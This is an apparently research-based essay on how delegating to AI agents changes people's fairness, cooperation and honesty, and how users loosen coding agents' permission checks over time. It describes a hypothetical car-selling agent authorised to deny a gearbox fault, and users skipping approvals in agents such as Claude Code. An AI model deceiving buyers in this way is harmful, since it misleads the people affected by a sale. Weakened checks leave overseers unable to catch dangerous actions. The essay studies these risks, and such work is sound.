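In several experiments on sharing and cooperation, people treated others better when they decided in advance than when they decided on the spot. Many participants gave their decisions to a software agent, but filling in a form beforehand had much the same effect. This finding and the die-roll result, that people cheated more through a machine, can both be true because the die-roll experiments tested whether people told the truth, not whether they shared money fairly.

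### Choosing now for later

In four experiments on donations, public policy and self-improvement, Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Future lock-in*, found that participants were more likely to choose what they thought they should do when the choice would take effect later. One policy would have cut petrol consumption by raising the price. According to *Help People Do the Right Thing* in Stanford Social Innovation Review, many people think they should use less petrol, but few want to pay more for it. Half of the participants read that the policy would start in the distant future, for example in two years, and the other half read that it would start as soon as possible. Support was higher among those who expected the delay.

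A delay postpones what people have to give up, which could explain the result by itself. But Rogers and Bazerman also produced the effect without changing the choice, by getting people to focus on a different time. They found that people think more abstractly when guided by their should self than by their want self, and that this partly explains why distance in time favors the should self.

It is unclear how much of this applies to an AI agent. The experiments compared starting soon with starting much later. A car seller's agent may start answering messages a minute after set-up, but a buyer might not ask about the gearbox for three weeks, so the seller could think of the disclosure rule as applying either tonight or later.

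Inviting people to commit in advance can also backfire. Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Save More Today or Tomorrow*, ran a field experiment on retirement saving with 5,196 people. Offering the choice to raise contributions now or later, side by side, reduced how much people saved. The researchers also surveyed 229 industry professionals and 85 marketing professors, and 74% of the professionals and 62% of the professors wrongly predicted that adding the "later" option would increase saving.

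Reiff and colleagues think that people read a recommendation into the way an offer is made. In their account, offering "now" and "later" together implies that either is fine, so acting seems less urgent than when "later" is offered only after someone has declined "now". Two laboratory studies with 5,080 people supported this. Participants inferred less urgency when the options were offered together than when they were offered in sequence, and those who inferred more urgency were more likely to do what was recommended.

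Saving for retirement is a matter of prudence rather than ethics, so the finding may not apply to honesty. If it does, a seller whose app asks them to "add known faults now or later" could get the impression that disclosure can wait.

### Fairer offers through an agent

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a prize and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The impunity game has the same rules except that the proposer keeps their own share after a rejection, so rejecting an offer hurts only the player who rejects it.

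In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) had people play both games, either directly or through a simple agent that did exactly what they told it. In the first experiment, 197 people in the United States divided 20 tickets for a $30 lottery, so an even split would have been ten. They offered an average of 7.22 tickets through an agent and 6.39 when they made the offer themselves. The difference is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

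People also offered less when the other player had an agent (6.34 tickets) than when a person would answer (7.27). Proposing through an agent raised offers by 0.83 tickets, and having an agent respond lowered them by 0.93. If the two effects simply add up, they nearly cancel out when both sides use agents.

In the second experiment, 198 people received an unfair offer of two or three tickets out of 20. Those who answered directly accepted it 62% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had told an agent beforehand which offers to take. If refusing an unfair offer counts as acting well, the delegation gap is minus 23 percentage points.

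People who used an agent also felt more distant from the other player. Earlier research had linked distance to less fairness, so de Melo and colleagues concluded that something else about programming an agent must be making people stricter.

Their third experiment tested whether the machine mattered by adding a group that used the strategy method, in which people state in advance what they will do in every possible situation. These participants marked whether they would accept each offer from 0 to 20 tickets, with no mention of an agent of their own.

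| How people answered an unfair offer | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 60% | 40% |
| Through an agent | 45% | 55% |
| Strategy method, without an agent | 46% | 54% |

The agent and the strategy method gave almost identical results among these 300 people, so when people decided seems to have mattered more than whether they used an agent. De Melo and colleagues argue that someone who has to cover every possible offer looks for a rule that makes sense for all of them, such as a fairness norm. Someone considering a single offer only has to decide whether, for example, three tickets are better than none.

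This explanation fits the second and third experiments better than the first. In the first, proposers only had to tell their agent what to offer, so they had no instructions for different situations to make consistent. Planning ahead may still have made them more reflective, but the experiment did not test that.

Research on the strategy method without machines is also mixed. De Melo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek and two other economists, which found that the method leads people to make larger offers in the ultimatum game and to reject unfair ones more often. They also cite Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness, who found no difference in two other games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

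The refusals resemble the forecasts in the job interview study, where women predicted more defiance than the real applicants showed. It is easier to decide in advance to reject an insulting offer than to reject three tickets when they are offered. Unlike the forecasts, though, the advance decisions in these games took effect. A flattering forecast may therefore come true if people turn it into an instruction while they still believe it. This is an inference, because de Melo and colleagues did not collect predictions from the people who answered directly.

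### Fair or merely tough?

In the fourth experiment, 96 people sold a consignment of mobile phones to a buyer who made a series of poor offers. The seller could earn up to 760 points, depending on the price, warranty and financing terms, and each point became a ticket for a $30 lottery. The buyer's first offer was worth 30 points, and none was worth more than 160. Sellers either negotiated directly or trained an agent by showing it how they would respond to three sample offers in each round.

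Only 23% of those with agents reached a deal, compared with 44% of those who negotiated directly. The sellers with agents also conceded much less. Their last demand averaged 484 points, against 307 for the others.

De Melo and colleagues count this as further evidence of concern for fairness, because the buyer was being unfair. But the sellers did not know what the deal was worth to the buyer, so they could not have been aiming for an even split, and people who simply wanted more money might have made the same demands. In 2004 Barbara Grosz and her colleagues also found that people made more demanding agents in a negotiation game, but de Melo and colleagues list that result as a sign that people may program agents to be less fair.

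The same doubt applies to the refusals in the ultimatum game, since someone may turn down a bad offer out of pride or spite. The impunity game narrows the possible motives, because a refusal there can't hurt the proposer. The larger offers in the first experiment are the clearest evidence of fairness, since the people who made them gave up tickets to someone else, but the effect was also smallest there.

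Toughness and fairness could lead a car seller to give quite different instructions. A seller who decides in advance to be tough might tell the agent not to go below $7,500, while one who decides to be fair might tell it to take the gearbox into account when setting the price.

### Cars programmed to cooperate

In 2019 the same three researchers published *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, which reports five experiments with 1,225 volunteers. Participants imagined that the car they were travelling in had stopped, and chose whether to run the air conditioning. Running it would make them more comfortable but would be worse for the environment, and so for everyone.

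Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, which had 96 participants. Each played ten rounds with three other people, and all four chose at the same time without talking. The game was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by being selfish whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all of them cooperate. Half of the participants decided as they went along, and half programmed a self-driving car in advance. Those who programmed the car were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off, which was the cooperative choice. The effect did not depend on how selfish or selfless participants said they were.

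Gratch explained in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) that the researchers had expected the opposite, because research on human intermediaries had led them to think AI representatives might make people more selfish.

Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that people notice selfish short-term rewards less when they program a car than when they drive it. At each stop, a driver gains immediately from switching on the air conditioning. Someone setting up a car at home has no particular stop in mind, so the shared benefit counts for more. This is almost the reverse of ethical fading, because people lose sight of the selfish side of the decision rather than the moral side. The paper's second experiment tested this explanation and supported it.

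The participants chose on a computer, though, and none of them was actually hot. A real driver in a stuffy car would feel a stronger temptation, which might widen the gap between programming and driving. It might also make people who had programmed the car reach for the switch.

In the third experiment, people could reprogram their cars during the interaction and still cooperated more than those who decided at each stop, so the effect does not depend on a binding commitment. The effect also appeared in the fifth experiment, which used an abstract version of the dilemma without cars. This makes it less likely that people were just following ideas about how a good self-driving car should behave.

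All five experiments are about owners who set the rules themselves. The researchers note that manufacturers and governments may also influence those rules, and that their interests may conflict with the owner's.

### Groups of agents with a shared target

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) studied a game in which six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, each player can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it.

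The researchers compared people who played for themselves with people who delegated in one of two ways. Some delegators picked one of five ready-made agents, which the researchers labelled only with letters to avoid hinting at which was fair. Others set up an agent by choosing its first contribution, a threshold, and how much it would give when the rest of the group had contributed more than, less than or exactly that threshold. Both groups of delegators made their choices before the first round and could not change them.

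| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Ready-made agents | 15 | 87% |
| Customised agents | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

There are too few groups to be confident that delegation helped. Four of the 12 human groups failed, compared with three of the 23 groups made up only of agents. If the seven failures were spread at random across all 35 groups, four or more would be in human groups about 16% of the time.

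Only 8% of the 48 people who customised an agent told it never to contribute. 31% had theirs give two units every round, which is exactly a fair share, and 41% chose agents that mostly made up for other people's shortfalls. This last approach can also be selfish, because it lets others contribute first.

Contributing in this game can also serve a player's own interest. If all six players give a fair share, each is sure to keep 20 units. If nobody gives anything, each has a 10% chance of keeping 40 units, which is worth four on average. A self-interested person who expects the others to give their share therefore has good reason to do the same. By contrast, when a seller lies about a gearbox, the seller gains and only the buyer loses.

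Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment device, because people can't abandon their plan when they feel betrayed or see a chance to let others pay. In the air-conditioning experiments, people cooperated more even when they could change their programs, so commitment probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Most participants in the fund game said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had customised their agents were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked one from the list.

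People also misjudged the agents. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

### Teaching an AI by example

People also seem to act more fairly when they think a machine is learning from them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five studies in which people played the ultimatum game against humans or an AI. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to play.

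Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who divided sums of $1 to $6. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, those who believed they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money, and they kept doing so after hearing that the training had ended.

The participants may not have been trying to make AI more ethical. In WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says the researchers did not ask about motives, and that the set-up may merely have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Rejecting such offers is also an ambiguous sign of fairness, because the person who does it stands to benefit if the AI learns to do the same.

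In the die-roll experiments, people who trained a machine were less honest than those who reported the rolls themselves. They trained it by choosing a ready-made set of past reports, whereas Treiman's participants produced the examples themselves, one decision at a time. It may be easier to choose a stranger's lies for a machine to copy than to tell the lies oneself. Since one task tested honesty and the other fairness, comparing them can't show whether this is true.

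### When people allow an agent more than themselves

In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) questioned whether people who program agents really become "paragons of moral behavior". Gratch, who had worked on the fairness experiments, was a co-author. In their first study, 741 people imagined negotiating for something important to them, such as a car or a house, either in person or by programming an agent to do it. They then rated how willing they were to authorise each of 17 tactics, from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly).

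Ten of the tactics made up a scale of deception. One was denying true information that weakens one's position, as the car seller does by telling a buyer that the gearbox is fine. Another was exaggerating one's alternatives, as the seller does by inventing a rival buyer.

People who imagined using an agent scored 4.17 on this scale, and people who imagined negotiating in person scored 3.86. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.001) but only about a quarter of a standard deviation. It was concentrated among less experienced negotiators. Experienced negotiators accepted more deception than novices when imagining negotiating in person, but experience made no clear difference when imagining an agent.

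Besides lying, the scale includes hiding one's bottom line, which many negotiators consider normal, and showing anger to win concessions. Across the whole sample, people were much more willing to withhold information (5.09) than to misrepresent it (3.69). Mell and colleagues compare negotiating through an agent with negotiating in person only on the combined scale, so the gap could come mostly from secrecy or staged anger rather than lying.

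The participants didn't negotiate or earn money either. Those who imagined bargaining in person were predicting their own behavior, and earlier experiments show that people often do this too favorably. If they claimed to be more honest than they would be, while the others described an agent more frankly, the same gap would appear even if delegation had no effect on conduct. Mell and colleagues did use real money in a later study, which examined how a bad experience changes people's settings.

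People also make an exception for themselves with self-driving cars. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published surveys about how such cars should behave when a crash is unavoidable. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* reports that 76% of participants preferred cars to save as many lives as possible. But when they rated their willingness to buy on a scale that went up to 100, they gave 50 to a car that would protect them and their family, and 19 to one that would sacrifice them. They also said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to save the most lives.

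Here, thinking ahead did not weaken selfish interests. People could picture losing their own life rather than a few minutes of cool air. But the surveys compared what people approved of with what they would buy, and did not test how they would drive. A driver with half a second to react might also swerve to save themselves, so the results don't show whether programming a car makes people more or less selfish than driving one. De Melo adds that everyday conflicts between private and shared interests may be more common than life-and-death choices.

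### Why do the results differ?

The experiments that found better conduct mostly measured cooperation or fairness, while those that found worse conduct measured honesty or attitudes to deception. This difference could matter because people often disagree about what a fair share is, and deciding in advance gives them time to settle on an answer. People reporting a die roll don't need that time because they already know which number is honest.

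Part of the contrast may come from how well people behave when they don't delegate. In the die-roll task, nearly everyone who acted for themselves was honest, so delegation could lower honesty far more than raise it. In the ultimatum and impunity games, people who acted for themselves gave away about a third of their tickets and refused about 40% of unfair offers, which left plenty of room for improvement.

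The studies also differed in how exactly people had to state what they wanted. De Melo's participants told their agents what to offer or which offers to accept, so they could not ask for a good result and let the machine decide how to get it. That would help explain why they behaved better than people who set a goal on a dial, but not why people who wrote explicit rules still cheated more at dice than people who reported their own rolls.

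The cheating by rule-writers is a problem for the strategy-method explanation in particular. They had to write rules for all six faces of the die in advance, which is essentially the strategy method. If covering every situation in advance always strengthened people's respect for norms, the rule-writers should have been at least as honest as everyone else.

The salience explanation fits the evidence somewhat better, since it depends on what a person notices while giving the instruction. A dial labeled "maximize profit" at one end makes the selfish reward obvious, whereas the owner of a self-driving car who gives instructions in advance has only a distant idea of how a warm afternoon will feel. Salience could therefore make instructions either fairer or more selfish, depending on the interface. Researchers have not tested this in the die-roll task.

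The wrongs also differ in how easily people can deny them. A proposer who offers two tickets out of 20 knows the other player will see a stingy offer, even if it is anonymous. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves they never asked for a lie. But Mell's participants were more permissive with an agent even though the tactics they rated had blunt descriptions, such as "intentionally misrepresents". People apparently don't need deniability to say they would allow deception, though it may matter more when they have to go through with it.

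Only some of these contrasts have appeared within a single experiment, where everything else stays the same.

| Contrast | Compared within one of these experiments? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or in person, when sharing money | Yes, by de Melo and colleagues | Slightly larger offers through an agent |
| Agent or in person, when reporting dice | Yes, by Köbis and colleagues | Less honesty through an agent |
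| Agent or advance decision without one | Yes, by de Melo and colleagues, for unfair offers | No difference |
| Explicit rules or a vague goal | Yes, by Köbis and colleagues, for dice | Far less honesty with a vague goal |
| Cooperation or honesty | No | Unknown |
| Visible or deniable wrong | Not separately | Unknown |

The dial differs from rules in two ways, because the goal it sets is vaguer and also easier to deny. A dial with a plain warning about false reports would help separate the two effects. Separating cooperation from honesty would take an experiment in which people use the same interface both to divide money and to report a fact that affects their pay. Some would act in person, some would decide in advance without a machine, and some would instruct an agent.

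An agent that sells a car has to bargain over the price and answer questions about the gearbox. Deciding in advance may make the seller a little fairer or a little tougher on price, but the die-roll results suggest that the seller may let the agent be more dishonest about the gearbox than they would be in person. The same set-up screen could therefore make the instruction about price fairer and the one about the gearbox less honest.

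## Do people keep the limits they set once the agent is working?

People revise their agents' limits after experience, but they don't always loosen them. In one experiment, people allowed somewhat more deception after a tough negotiation and somewhat less after a fair one, though only the decrease was statistically significant. People who use programming agents grant them broader permissions over time, partly because they have seen the agents work well and partly because they stop reading the permission requests.

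### How a limit comes loose

Suppose the car seller told the agent to mention the gearbox to every buyer, and after three weeks only one buyer is left. In the want/should model, the seller's want self may be dominant by the time that buyer's message arrives. The rule holds only if the seller doesn't change it.

The seller could delete the rule or tell the agent to ignore it for this buyer, but would then know they were going back on a decision. A new prompt can weaken the rule less obviously. If the seller writes "I need this sold by Friday", the rule stays in the settings, but the agent now has to weigh it against a deadline. That makes a lie more likely, even though the seller never decided to allow one.

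People can also widen a permission while approving something harmless, as in Claude Code. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar option that lasts for the session, according to the company's *Running Codex safely*. If the car-selling app asks before answering questions about the car's condition, and the first question is about the tyres, a seller who taps "always allow" while thinking about the tyres also lets the agent answer the later question about the gearbox.

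Users cannot change some limits. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* points out that Google lets developers adjust its Gemini models' filters for harassment and hate speech but always blocks certain core harms. Only Google could loosen those blocks, and companies do sometimes loosen their own commitments.

Someone who loosens a limit may be correcting it rather than lapsing. A seller who set a rule because of a faulty gearbox, for example, should delete it once a mechanic repairs the gearbox. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents that found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. Telling a lapse from a correction requires knowing what the person learned between setting the limit and loosening it.

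### After one tough negotiation

The third study by Mell and colleagues directly measured revisions to an agent's tactics. It had 190 participants in the United States, after the researchers excluded 45 who failed an attention check or ran out of time. Participants read that they had just bought an AI agent that could negotiate for them, and set its tactics on the same seven-point scale as in the first study. Before the agent started work, they spent ten minutes negotiating for themselves. Then they set its tactics again.

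In the negotiation, participants divided 20 items with a program that supposedly represented another participant. Neither side knew how much the items were worth to the other, and a high score improved a participant's chances in a prize lottery. Of the participants, 110 faced a tough opponent that opened by demanding nearly everything and conceded slowly. The other 80 faced an opponent that made fair offers throughout. Some opponents of each kind were polite and others were rude. One rude opponent answered a complaint about its offer with "Well, so does your face!" None of the opponents lied or withheld information when asked.

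| Tactics | Before and after a tough opponent | Before and after a fair opponent |
|---|---|---|
| All deceptive tactics | 4.10 to 4.32 (+0.22) | 4.30 to 3.99 (−0.31) |
| Misrepresentation | 3.63 to 4.09 (+0.46) | 3.96 to 3.84 (−0.12) |
| Displays of negative emotion | 3.59 to 3.99 (+0.40) | 3.93 to 3.50 (−0.43) |

The study gives average ratings, not the share of people with honest limits, so the revision gap here is the second rating minus the first. For all deceptive tactics, people on average loosened their agents' limits after a tough opponent (a gap of 0.22 points) and tightened them after a fair one (−0.31). Rudeness made no reliable difference.

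The two groups changed in significantly different ways (p = 0.02), but the evidence that tough opponents made people more deceptive is much weaker. The rise of 0.22 among people who faced them was not significant (p = 0.16, 95% confidence interval about −0.09 to 0.53). The other group's fall of 0.31 was significant (p = 0.03), so the only group whose average reliably changed became more honest. Across all 190 people, the two changes cancel out almost exactly, and the average was 4.18 both before and after.

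The groups' ratings also differed by 0.20 points before anyone had negotiated. Groups that start high or low by chance tend to drift back towards the average, which would have moved these two in the directions that Mell and colleagues observed. After the negotiation, the ratings differed by 0.33 points, only about one and a half times the standard error of that difference.

Even after people faced a tough opponent, their combined ratings averaged close to 4, the midpoint between never and certainly. This doesn't support Mell and colleagues' conclusion that exposure to tough negotiators is enough to make people "forsake their qualms and embrace deception".

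The evidence is stronger for outright lying. *Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018), an earlier report of the same experiment, gives separate results for each kind of tactic. Willingness to misrepresent facts rose by 0.46 points after a tough opponent, and the groups' changes differed significantly (p = 0.03). Willingness to withhold information fell among participants as a whole, from 5.19 to 4.91, which partly hid the rise in misrepresentation in the combined score. A seller whose agent denies the gearbox fault is misrepresenting a fact, so the misrepresentation result is the more relevant one. However, the researchers tested several results, which makes a chance finding more likely.

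The researchers did not ask people why they changed their settings. They suggest that participants may have responded to a tough opponent by getting tougher themselves, or learned from their opponent that hard bargaining was normal. Losing points does not seem to be the reason, because the result held after the researchers controlled for the score.

The participants never saw their own agents at work. They changed the settings after bargaining in person for ten minutes, whereas a car seller would change them after weeks of reading an agent's messages and waiting for a sale. Nobody has tested whether that experience makes people more or less willing to let an agent lie.

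### A surprise second game

A smaller contribution can reflect a better-informed choice rather than a moral lapse. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) let people reprogram their agents in a version of the common-fund game. The 460 participants played in 115 groups of four. Each person again started with 40 units, here worth 10p each, but the target was 80 units and missing it carried a 50% risk of losing everything.

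Some people decided for themselves in every round. Others filled in a table that set how much an agent would give first, how it would respond to the rest of the group, and when it would switch to a second strategy. They could not change the agent during the game. Afterwards they saw how everyone had done and how the others had programmed their agents. The researchers then announced a second game with the same group, and those who had delegated could revise their settings.

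Among delegating groups whose agents could give 0, 2 or 4 units a round, the average total fell 13%, from 91.78 units in the first game to 79.85. The target was 80 and no one gained from units above it, so the average group in the first game had overpaid by almost 12 units, or about 29p a person. The decline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people became less generous.

Individuals also seem to have adjusted their contributions to reach the target. People who had delegated gave more if their group had failed in the first game, and less if it had succeeded. Part of this pattern would appear by chance, because groups that fail have low totals by definition and tend to do better next time. Still, people trying to leave the cost to others would have had little reason to give more after a failure.

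People who played for themselves, by contrast, gave less on average in the second game whether or not they had succeeded in the first. Groups that had failed gave especially little, though there were only seven of them. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who delegate may see a low contribution as a programming mistake rather than a betrayal, or may stay calmer because they decide in advance. Participants in de Melo's air-conditioning experiments also stayed more cooperative when they could reprogram their cars.

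However, groups that delegated reached the target less often. In the first game, 42 of the 71 delegating groups reached it (59%), compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves (84%). The agents aimed for roughly the right total but often missed it, and a near miss was expensive. Suppose each member of a group gives 19 units, for a total of 76. Each keeps 21 units but has a 50% chance of losing them, so they are worth 10.5 on average. If each member had given one more unit, they would all have been sure of keeping 20.

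A person who sees the fund at 76 near the end can add what is missing, but someone who has delegated cannot step in. Here, people would have done better if they could have overridden their instructions. An average close to 80 also leaves no margin for error, so overpaying in the first game was not entirely wasteful for people who could not predict what the other agents would do.

### How often do users approve what an agent asks?

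Companies that make programming agents have the largest records of people adjusting limits while an agent works. These limits mostly protect the user's own files and systems, so loosening them isn't dishonest. The records are still evidence of whether people keep checking an agent as they intended when they set it up.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

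Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action, although they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some system commands run without a permission request, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the permission checks.

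*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI users who similarly switch to unrestricted access, write rules that are too broad, or approve commands they don't fully understand.

### Justified trust or declining care?

In its February study, Anthropic interprets the change mainly as growing trust. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It makes sense to check an agent less when it makes fewer mistakes. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default, so some people may have been changing a setting that never suited them.

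On this view, experienced users have stopped approving every step but still watch and step in when something goes wrong. The increase in interruptions is weak evidence of that, because users who have turned off approval requests have to interrupt the agent to stop it, while those who approve each action can simply refuse. The increase is also small, as the technology news site The Decoder stresses. And people who distrust an agent may give up on it well before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group in the data.

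The 97% approval rate is also a poor measure of how carefully people review requests, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that an attentive user catches 17% of the dangerous ones while a tired user catches 5%. If both approve everything else, their approval rates differ by about 0.01 percentage points. People reject 39% of plans, so they do engage with some questions, but they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

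A controlled study provides better evidence that people become less careful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and the overall figure may exaggerate people's carelessness. But they had equally little at stake early and late in a session, so having little at stake doesn't easily explain why their refusals became rarer.

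In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly found that software practitioners became less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests. People may therefore keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work, rather than trust. As the software developer Simon Willison puts it, "Confirmation fatigue is real". Earlier research reviewed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, and that they monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else.

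An agent's requests for approval can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that looks routine but runs a set-up script, so approving it means approving whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 problem reports the paper analyses, 105 involved failures of user review, including 80 in which people had turned on automatic approval. These reports leave out the times when automatic approval did no harm, so they can't be used to estimate how risky it is.

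People probably check an agent less both because they come to trust it and because they grow less careful. Over months, they learn what the agent does well and have good reason to check it less. Within a single session, their attention drops too quickly for the agent's record to explain it. A car seller who approves 50 accurate replies about tyres and mileage could also approve the one that denies the gearbox fault, even if their attitude to lying hasn't changed. They would have stopped paying attention, which could happen even to someone who correctly predicted their own honesty. But no one has tested whether people miss a dishonest message as easily as they miss a dangerous command.

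### Why might people stop wanting a moral AI?

Strict limits could also become less popular without anyone giving in to temptation or ceasing to pay attention. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, by Wallice Ao and Jiabin Wu, describes how this might happen when only the mix of people in the population changes.

Pairs of strangers play a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's numerical example, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators get an extra 3 units of satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so they want to cooperate with anyone who will do the same. Players can't tell which type their partner is.

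Without AI, a conditional cooperator cooperates only if there is at least a 50% chance that the other person will too. If the other person cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 6p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), and the two are equal when p is one half. When conditional cooperators make up less than half of the population, everyone defects.

Suppose people can act through either a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, and each side can see which one the other has chosen. Conditional cooperators will cooperate with anyone who uses the moral AI, because they know their cooperation will be returned. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, the first person to adopt the moral AI can expect 6x, compared with 1 when everyone defects, so adopting it is worthwhile once x is above one sixth. Selfish people never choose the moral AI in this version of the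 model, because they do better by exploiting those who use it.

If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, the paper's formula implies that 60% of them adopt the moral AI. Their average payoffs, leaving out the extra satisfaction, are as follows.

| Preference type | AI | Average material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | Moral | 1.0 |
| Conditional cooperator | Unconstrained | 1.4 |
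| Selfish | Unconstrained | 1.8 |

Conditional cooperators do equally well with either AI if the satisfaction they get from mutual cooperation is counted. But the model assumes that types with higher material payoffs become more common over time, as might happen if honest dealers made less money and went out of business. The share of conditional cooperators then falls to one sixth, at which point nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects.

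People who later give up the moral AI still have the same values. They give it up because too few people are left who would return their cooperation. So if a survey found fewer people choosing strict limits each year, that would not show whether individuals had become less principled.

Letting users get around the limit occasionally does not solve the problem. If the moral AI leaves its user free to defect 10% of the time, it stays attractive until conditional cooperators fall to about 15.5% of the population, slightly below one sixth, so fewer of them remain at the end. If people can see the other side's AI only 80% of the time, the moral AI loses its appeal sooner, so the decline stops at about 21%.

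The paper has no data on whether any of this is happening. Its result also depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet, but a car buyer can walk away. If people can refuse in the model, one possible outcome is that everyone insists on dealing with a moral AI. Selfish people then adopt it too, because they can't trade without it, and both types earn the same. Outcomes in which selfish people earn more are also possible, and the model does not predict which one a real market would reach.

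## Are the designers of AI agents better at predicting their own conduct?

Designers have some protection against mispredicting their own conduct that the car seller lacks. They usually decide in groups, other people review their decisions, and someone writes them down. But they face competitors and seldom meet the people their products affect. AI companies' public promises let outsiders check what designers expected of themselves, although a company can revise a promise for reasons other than bad forecasting.

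### What changes when a team sets the limits?

Suppose the company designing the car seller's app has to decide whether its agents may deny a car's faults. A product manager, a lawyer and several engineers discuss the question in March and agree to forbid it. By September a rival's agents are selling cars two days faster, and the team meets to discuss the question again.

The team should make fewer errors than the seller from remembering its past conduct too favorably, because the minutes of the March meeting record what everyone agreed. A passing temptation should also do less damage, since several people would have to give in to it. Colleagues can also correct each other's forecasts. The Cornell students predicted their peers' generosity much better than their own, so an engineer may predict the product manager's reaction to falling sales better than the product manager can, though this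 helps only if someone asks the engineer.

Ethical fading could get worse. By September the team may be talking about response strategy and sales rates without mentioning a buyer stuck at the roadside. One person writes the rule, another tests it and a third measures sales, so nobody has to tell a lie or watch a buyer believe it. Competition adds to this if Rees and colleagues are right that it narrows attention.

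Social pressure could help or harm. An engineer whose manager wants a looser rule may be much more likely to refuse if colleagues object first, as the Palermo students were.

Unlike an individual, a company can also mispredict its own conduct because its staff changes. A company that promises to do something in three years is partly predicting the conduct of people it hasn't hired yet, so its founders could know themselves perfectly and still be wrong.

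These are inferences from experiments on individuals, not findings about product teams.

### What do software developers say they would do?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, affects developers' choices. The 63 students and 105 experienced developers in the study imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. In each of 11 dilemmas, seven of them based on questions that developers had posted online, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

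About half of the participants read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any of the 11 dilemmas.

Both groups had just read a reminder about ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal. It was also too small to detect moderate effects. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly during official tests. Based on the published counts, 43% of the professionals who saw the code and 38% of those who did not would write test-evading software. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 13 points lower with the code to 24 points higher.

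Altogether, 40% of the professionals and 19% of the students said they would write the software. The professionals who admitted this may have been frank about what they would do for an employer, or may not have seen much wrong with it. McNamara and colleagues recorded only what people said they would do, so we can't tell whether 40% is higher or lower than the share of professionals who would actually write it.

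None of the 19 students who later mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Knowing how such a case ended may have put them off. But students who follow that kind of news may already have cared more about ethics.

The researchers had hoped to use developers' own experiences. After pilot interviews with six software engineering researchers, they concluded that people might not recall any ethical decisions they had made at work, or might not want to discuss them face to face. People who recall none may have stopped noticing them, which would be consistent with ethical fading, but an interviewer would find it hard to tell them from people who are reluctant to talk.

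### How well have companies kept their promises?

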